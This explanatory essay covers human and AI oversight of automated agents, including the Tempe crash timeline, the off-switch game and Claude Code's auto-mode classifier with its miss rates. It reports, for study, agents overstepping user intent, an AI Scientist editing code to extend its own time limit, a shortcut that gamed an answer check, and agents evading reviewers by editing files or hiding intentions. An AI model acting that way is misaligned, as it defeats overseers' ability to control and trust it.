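Reviewing an AI's conversations can be dull work. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who read conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week for three months. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback had an effect, with some reason, since it was incorporated into the assistant only once during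 the study. A study of eight tutors on one course can't show how common these problems are, and this one examined what the work was like for the tutors, not how many faults they caught.

### Enough time to intervene

A monitor can prevent harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*,

where *T* is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the irreversible effect. The time to act includes however long the intervention takes to work.

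Suppose the wholesaler's software holds each transfer for 60 minutes and the clerk checks the queue every half hour. In the worst case, she needs 47 minutes to stop the €18,400 transfer: 30 to notice it, one to see that the account is new, 15 to reach the supplier by phone and one to cancel. If she checks once an hour, the worst case is 77 minutes and the money may be gone. She can't stop the transfer at all overnight or if the bank pays instantly.

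A database can be harder to protect, because an agent might delete all the customer records in two seconds, before anyone has finished reading the command. If the company makes a backup every night and keeps it for 14 days, *T* becomes 14 days for everything in the backup but is still two seconds for anything staff entered after the last one. A weekly review would then catch the deletion in time to restore most of the records, while a monthly one might not. If the agent can also delete the backups, *T* is again only seconds for all the records.

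So *T* depends partly on design. A company can often gain more by holding payments longer or protecting its backups than by asking staff to react faster. There is much less scope for this with a moving car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

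| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
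| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

The car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The timing condition was therefore narrowly met for an operator watching the road, but not for one relying on the alert, which left only 0.2 seconds.

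The operator failed to pay attention, which the best available overseer would have done. She was streaming a video throughout the trip and spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. The late alert was a structural failure, because no operator could have used it. Uber had suppressed emergency braking for that second to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. To avoid possible radar interference, it had also switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, which might have prevented the crash.

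The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Cameras inside the test cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, so this check on the operators failed too. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, who had to note unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road.

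About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Such an uneventful record gives an operator little reason to keep watching. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting automation failures when failures are rare, and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". The FAA found that attention declines within minutes, but even a rested monitor at the start of a shift may look away because she has learned to expect nothing to happen.

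### The practice that automation takes away

Inattention is only part of the difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's "irony of automation" as arising from the operator's loss of skill and of awareness of the situation.

Operators lose skill because the machine takes over the routine cases on which they used to practise. If a system fails once every 500 hours, an operator who works 1,500 hours a year deals with three failures in that time. These cases are also likely to be harder than the ones she used to handle, because the machine failed on them.

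Awareness can fade within a single shift. A pilot flying by hand already knows the plane's speed, height and recent behaviour, but one who suddenly takes over from the autopilot has to work them out. In the timing condition, lost awareness lengthens *t*(understand), while lost skill lengthens *t*(act) or makes the action wrong. Mitchell and colleagues report that programmers who supervise coding agents similarly become so distant from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems.

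Better automation can still be safer overall, even when the people monitoring it catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old system makes 100 serious errors a year and its operators catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. A new system makes ten, and its out-of-practice operators catch 40 per cent, so six get through. The danger is that the company will assume its operators still catch 80 per cent, or give the new system more consequential work because of that assumption.

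### Doctors who examine patients with and without AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

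*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They were still using AI on other days, although Fortune (2025) described them as having had it taken away.

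The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the periods, mostly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The fall persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors or a different mix of illnesses could still explain part of it. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

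Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI. This is also below the 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with AI making up only some of the loss, or adenomas may have been harder to find in the second period, with or without AI.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

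| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a moderate change in that group. They were also gaining ordinary experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss.

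The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their own doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill, which seems more plausible because doctors are unlikely to forget in three months what they had practised for decades. Someone who monitors an AI system every day would have no chance to recover the habit, because her system is never off for long enough.

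### Following what an agent does

Unlike a driver, who can see a pedestrian through the windscreen, someone who supervises an AI agent mostly sees text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes an experiment in which a team of five AI agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

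Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to measure how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. An agent instead used one fly to represent the group. By luck, this fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. Anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it. The researchers found the shortcut when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

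In another task, an agent had to decide from video data when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher did a quick check by plotting the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If they don't, something is wrong, but the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent can cause this error when it moves data between them.

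From cases like these, Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight of an agent has four components:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails;
- observation of its actions, including the intermediate steps;
- control over its behaviour, such as which tools it may use;
- intervention in time to correct a failure.

They find that developers tend to provide the last of these, and sometimes control, while neglecting the first two. A scrolling log is easy to build, but users can't tell from it which of a thousand lines matters. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues chosen for the task, as the plot of the fly's legs does. At the wholesaler, these might be a list of payments to accounts the company has never used.

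The laboratory is better evidence about review than about live monitoring, because its team mostly studied finished runs. The team had time to investigate and a professional interest in finding faults, but still found the work difficult. This suggests that a clerk monitoring payments live, between other tasks, would find it harder. But this is an inference, and a payment is easier to check than the analysis of a fly's gait.

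### What a stop button can reach

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", partly because they could stop a task at any point. A stop button is a limited form of on-the-loop oversight, because it only lets the user halt the agent, not redirect it, and it works only if someone presses it.

A stop control also halts only the systems it is connected to. If the clerk halts the model, the bank still completes the transfers it has accepted, and any scheduled job or second agent that the first one started may keep running. To stop everything, she may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and access rights. The agent should also be unable to alter the control. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research, in which experiments ran past a time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend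 the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh also note that a pause button is no help unless the user can tell what the agent has done. The user needs the authority to press it, too. A clerk who suspects fraud but fears blame for delaying 200 payments may wait for her manager, which lengthens *t*(decide). Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations specify in advance who may halt an agent, cancel its access or require it to repeat the work.

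Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If the clerk stops it after it pays a supplier but before it marks the invoice as paid, the next run may pay the invoice again. Database engineers solve a similar problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A company usually can't do this across its own records and a bank's, so it needs a procedure for finding out what the agent had finished. In Tempe, the operator disengaged the driving system when she turned the wheel, but the car was still moving at 39 miles per hour.

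### The off-switch game

The systems discussed so far do not resist being stopped. A system that pursues a goal might, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask what would give a machine an incentive to leave its off switch working.

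In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and it has three options. It can act without asking, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

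Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

A human who judges perfectly allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring to a human who always approves is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, the same as acting without oversight.

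| Robot's move | Value in general | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | E[*U*] | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | E[max(*U*, 0)] | 6 |
| Defer to someone who always approves | E[*U*] | −2 |

The general result follows from the third row. max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either alternative, and strictly larger if the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is unsure what the human wants therefore gains from letting a perfect judge decide, but it would gain nothing if it were certain of *U*.

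As in the example of the three clerks, an imperfect judge allows good actions with probability *g* and bad ones with probability *b*. Deferring to her is worth 6*g* − 8*b*. Deferring to the careful clerk, with *g* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.2, is worth about 4.3. Deferring to the testers who approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands (*b* = 0.86), with an assumed *g* of 0.97, would be worth about −1.1. That is better than acting without asking, but a robot aiming for the best outcome would switch itself off instead.

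Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. In their model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The testers' approvals of clearly dangerous commands don't fit that pattern, so the model may underestimate how often tired reviewers make serious mistakes.

The toddler example also shows why the argument does not guarantee safety. The robot's reason to defer depends on its own estimate of how well the human judges. A system that considered competent adults as unreliable as the car considers the toddler would ignore them for the same reason, even if its estimate was wrong.

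The other main objections concern the assumptions:

- The robot already wants what is best for the human. Building a machine with that goal is a large part of the problem, and the game takes it as solved.
- The human knows the action's value. The wholesaler's clerk doesn't know whether the new account belongs to the supplier until she phones.
- Asking is free, and there is only one decision. With 2,000 actions an hour, neither is true.
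- The human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't propose anything useful. The game shows that a goal-directed machine need not resist its off switch, but it doesn't show that any existing system would accept being switched off. Researchers also test directly whether AI models comply with shutdown.

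### When acting by default is the better choice

The same arithmetic helps to explain when on-the-loop oversight makes sense. Suppose a perfect judge attends to an action in time with probability *m*. When she attends, a gate and a stop button give the same result. When she doesn't, the gate blocks the action, which is worth 0, while the stop button lets it through, which is worth E[*U*]. The advantage of the stop button is therefore

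(1 − *m*) × E[*U*].

For the action above, E[*U*] is −2. If the judge attends to 30 per cent of such actions, the stop button is worse than the gate by 1.4 per action. Suppose instead that filing an invoice correctly is worth 1, misfiling it is worth −10, and the agent misfiles one in a hundred. E[*U*] is then 0.89, and the stop button is better by about 0.62 per invoice. If an action does more good than harm on average without supervision, it's wasteful to hold it until somebody looks. The formula depends on an accurate estimate of harm, though, and a company that has never had its database deleted may underestimate the probability of a deletion.

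The main case for on-the-loop oversight is that it lets people supervise far more actions than they could approve. A monitor can concentrate on the few actions that look unusual, while reviewers sample the rest.

A prepared monitor may also protect better than an approver who checks carelessly. A monitor who stopped even half of the dangerous commands in time would prevent far more harm than Anthropic's testers did, despite being in a weaker position to intervene. It is unknown whether real monitors do that well. Finding out would require an experiment that gave the same bad actions to similar groups of people, with one group monitoring and the other approving.

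Preparing someone to monitor a system takes more than telling them to pay attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and kept the factory-fitted automatic braking on. A camera system alerted the operator if she looked away for several seconds and sent a report to her supervisor. Uber also limited each operator to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The wholesaler could hold each payment to a new account for an hour, alert the clerk to it, and have a colleague cover when she is away. The clerk might also process a few invoices by hand every week so that she still knows what a normal one looks like.

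## Judgment delegated in advance, to rules and to AI reviewers

A clerk who monitors payments has to be present to catch a bad one. The wholesaler could instead decide in advance how to check payments, either by writing a rule that the agent must never pay an account that isn't on the supplier list, or by having a second AI model approve or reject each payment. Both work when no clerk is on duty, and with either one a payment can go out without a person looking at the invoice.

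### Rules about kinds of action

Permission rules for agents are usually of three kinds. "Allow" lets a type of action run without a prompt, "never" (or "deny") blocks it, and "ask" sends it to a person. Baum and Laux call writing such rules *anticipatory* oversight and count it as a form of human-on-the-loop. The person who writes the rules shapes which actions are permissible but isn't causally necessary for any single action. She must also be able to see how the system behaves and revise the rules, because Baum and Laux regard a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design rather than oversight.

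An "allow" rule fails the necessity test for the individual action, because the payment goes out without anyone judging it. A "never" rule is the strictest form of default-block, since nobody can release the payment without changing the rule. It can also be hard to bypass. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, deny rules in Claude Code apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks. An "ask" rule is the same as the approval gate.

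A rule can only use facts that its author thought of. If the wholesaler allows payments to regular suppliers and the software matches the supplier's name, the €18,400 goes to whoever wrote the invoice. Matching the account number instead would stop the payment. A limit of €500 per payment would also stop it, unless the agent split it into 40 payments of €460. Even a diligent author can leave gaps like these, because they have to write the rule before the invoice exists.

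### An experiment with rules that users wrote

In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether people without software backgrounds write rules that protect them. Its 113 participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. There were three conditions:

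- *Case by case*: the participant allowed or denied every action.
- *Model review*: an AI model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant.
- *Written policy*: the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

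| Condition | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Written policy | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjustment, written policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that gap was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all required actions went ahead in every condition. Assignment was random at first, but 19 of the 35 people in the policy group joined later, when only that group was still open. Excluding them widened the gaps to 25.0 and 19.0 points.

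The written policies blocked less overreach mainly because most of their rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through, so participants had explicitly approved nine tenths of the overreach actions that ran.

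These participants approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, while people in the case-by-case group approved 40 per cent of the same seven actions. The reason for this difference is less clear. Those who objected most may have written "never" and so not seen a prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because even with the "never" blocks included, 60 per cent of overreach ran in the policy group. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. Participants reported high control in all three conditions, so their sense of control didn't indicate how well they were protected.

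The categories may also have been too coarse. Three of them covered both required actions and overreach, so "never" would have blocked something useful. Yet 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" for private information, even though every action in that category that day was overreach. They couldn't know this in advance, as is usual when writing a rule.

Overreach in this study means going beyond the assigned task, which isn't always harmful or unwelcome. In the case-by-case group, 88 per cent of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and may have welcomed the call.

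In the model-review condition, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three required ones. Participants should have refused seven of the ten prompts, but they approved 46 per cent of those seven. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, no overreach would have run and three of the 11 required actions would have failed. In the notation of the three clerks, that is a discernment (*g* − *b*) of 0.73, against about 0.51 for the people who made the final decisions. The exact numbers mean little because they come from one model's verdict on one script, but the result shows that sending people fewer and better-chosen requests doesn't ensure that they refuse the bad ones.

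### How broad standing permissions become

Programmers do write rules that decide an agent's requests in advance, mostly by approving them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent has written. The share with such permissions was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

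The pattern appears in more than one product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used its Codex agent had rules allowing every command beginning with "python". They attribute such rules to frustration with constant prompts. A user who writes one has nominally judged all commands of that kind, including any that would delete the customer database.

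Rules in plain language also need something to recognise the actions they cover. The software that accompanied the user-policy experiment used a language model to sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions, so an AI model was already deciding which actions a person's judgment applied to. In a separate test with a "never" rule, the system failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others.

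### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode goes further and puts an AI model in the approver's place. It is now the starting mode for most interactive sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the path of each action:

1. An allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. The user's own narrow permissions still count, but the software sets aside broad ones like the Python rule.
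2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, the classifier. It first acts as a fast filter and gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers it again and this time reasons in writing before it decides.
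5. If the answer is still to block, the software returns the denial to the agent with the reason and tells it to find a safer way, not a way round the block.
6. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user. If no user is connected, it ends the process.

Adding the reasoning stage to the fast filter reduces wrongful blocks but lets more overreach through. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the reasoning stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, the reasoning stage raised the share of misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent, because it also released some actions the filter had rightly stopped.

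Wrong blocks cause little disruption when the denial goes back to the agent. If ten of 10,000 calls were dangerous, these rates would give about eight correct blocks, 40 wrong ones and two dangerous calls that went through. Five in six blocks would be mistakes, but most would only make the agent retry once, and the user might never hear of them.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only actions that leave a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Users therefore answered three requests instead of 720.

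### What the reviewer doesn't see

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything the agent wrote about what it was doing, because the agent might justify an action with a persuasive but false claim, such as that the user had already approved it. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, such explanations defeated even a trustworthy display.

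The software also removes the results of earlier tool calls from the classifier's input. A web page or file may contain hostile text meant to redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and such text can't mislead a classifier that never receives it. A separate check scans this material and warns the agent. Without the tool results, though, the classifier sometimes can't identify where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

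When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's text and the tool results, it became worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had clearly requested. The classifier tries to predict what a command or script would do, but it can't observe the effects in a trial run, whereas the approvers in Wu, Chen and colleagues' Caper system could.

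Using a separate reviewer also helps avoid the bias that models can show when reviewing their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions. A model often rated an action more favourably when it appeared as the model's own previous turn in the conversation than in a fresh context. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. An agent that checks its own work in the same conversation is therefore a poor reviewer, and testing it on other models' actions would not reveal the problem.

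### Why the miss rates differ

The published miss rates for auto mode range from about 6 to 81 per cent.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Planted commands in the 1,053-tester study | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| Actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

In the study with 1,053 testers, people blocked 13.6 per cent of the planted commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, so it had no equivalent of approval fatigue. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and nothing the user had said made them look acceptable.

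The 52 real cases were harder. The danger in them came from the agent doing more than the user wanted while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. The sample is also small. Nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent, so the true rate may be no different from the 11 per cent. Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier between the two tests. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

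The 81 per cent figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk was not, and examined the agent's 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of these were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review by the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file.

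The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review, missing 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. Its discernment was about −0.02, no better than blocking at random. This was a stress test of the April version, and Ji and colleagues accept that the results don't contradict the figures for ordinary traffic. Anthropic had warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous. But real requests are often ambiguous, and those are the ones for which a second opinion would be most useful.

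Other tests provide weaker evidence about the reviewer than they appear to. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09 per cent, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster with coding agents that year, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 2.4 per cent of flagged auto-mode sessions, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users and their tasks.

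### Consent that nobody gave

In auto mode, the AI reviewer is nearly always available, and no action runs until it has ruled, apart from the exempt ones. If the reviewer counts as an appointed supervisor, judgment has become a precondition for action. But most actions pass on a one-word answer from the fast filter, which involves little judgment, and no person has judged the case. Liu wants human judgment to come before execution, so by Liu's standard the system still acts by default, even if it reliably waits for another machine's approval.

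The difference matters most for consent. A clerk who approves the €18,400 payment has consented to it, wisely or not. An AI reviewer can only infer from her earlier messages whether she would consent. If she wrote "pay this month's invoices" on Monday, the reviewer has to decide whether that instruction covers a large payment to an account the company has never used.

Anthropic's written rules for the classifier are strict. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and the question "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete copies on a shared server. In practice, the classifier sometimes accepted weak evidence of authorisation, such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of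 every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

It is harder to infer what the user authorised when one agent hands part of a job to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still be recognised as the first agent's idea, and checks the second agent's actions again at the end.

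One remedy is to stop inferring consent for the worst actions. By August 2026, Anthropic had listed sending code or secrets outside the organisation among the actions that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user seems to have said. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. This is again a "never" rule, although a model still has to recognise the action.

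Human approval only partly avoids the problem. The participants approved two thirds of the overreach put to them. Their consent was real, but many can't have thought about it for long, since they got through the whole day's decisions in about two minutes. Consent inferred by a careful reviewer may sometimes match a person's wishes better than her own hurried approval, but it can't bind her in the same way, because nobody asked her.

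### Errors that models share

An AI reviewer helps only if it notices the agent's mistakes, and the two often come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Two models were more likely to share a wrong answer if they came from the same developer. The same was true of pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers.

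*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend and tested how it affects AI judges. Nine judges marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge passed 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family, but only 67 per cent of those from a more accurate model.

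The obvious remedy is a reviewer from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps less than one might hope. If two reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of bad actions, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

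This follows from the formula. Suppose a reviewer misses 17 per cent of bad actions and we add a second one, using the correlations from that experiment for illustration.

| Second reviewer | Bad actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Same family, misses 17% | 8.0% |
| Different family, misses 17% | 6.6% |
| Same family, misses 8% | 5.0% |
| Fully independent, misses 17% | 2.9% |

A more accurate second reviewer from the same model family works better than a less accurate one from a different family. However, the experiment used fixed claims, and a model that reviews another model's own work may share more of that model's errors.

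Adding many reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes, which can never exceed 1/*φ*. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 votes and that no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better. Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got about two effective votes from 32 judges on a comparable measure.

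Good forecasters can make correlated errors without sharing a flaw, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlations that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports, 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 568 questions, therefore look worse than they are. The 17 per cent miss rate already includes the effect of any blind spots the reviewer and the agent share, since a Claude model was judging Claude's own actions. Auto mode may have caught more of the planted commands partly because they didn't come from the agent's own reasoning.

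### Who reviews the reviewer

An AI reviewer makes mistakes, as the agent it checks does, so it seems to need a reviewer too. A third model would share some of the errors of the first two, and a person who checked all the reviewer's decisions would be back to approving every action.

The regress can stop if people check the reviewer's reliability instead of its individual rulings. Sampling its approvals is slow when bad ones are rare. If one in 1,000 is bad, someone would have to read about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Planting bad actions is much more efficient, as it is with human reviewers. A hundred of them give a usable estimate of the miss rate, at least for that kind of action.

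Outsiders can also attack the reviewer. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, construct attacks that got past the classifier, then strengthened it and had Apollo test it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI also misled its reviewer into approving commands. They warn that the reviewer can't protect against an agent that hides its intentions, because such an agent could make its requests look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

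Someone also has to decide what the reviewer should block. Anthropic supplies more than 20 default rules, which users can change. In March, these rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the version everyone else works from. Anthropic's later settings reference lists such pushes as allowed. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, but a company that relies on the defaults leaves part of its judgment to a vendor that can revise them.

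### Whether the better detector should decide

Defenders of AI review can grant most of this and reply that stopping harm matters more than who stops it. The testers' results support them. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had let through. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught, so people and models seem to miss some of the same dangerous commands.

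That is a strong argument against asking a hurried person to approve everything, but it is weaker when a prepared person has only a few actions to approve. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews each action carefully, and calls it "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

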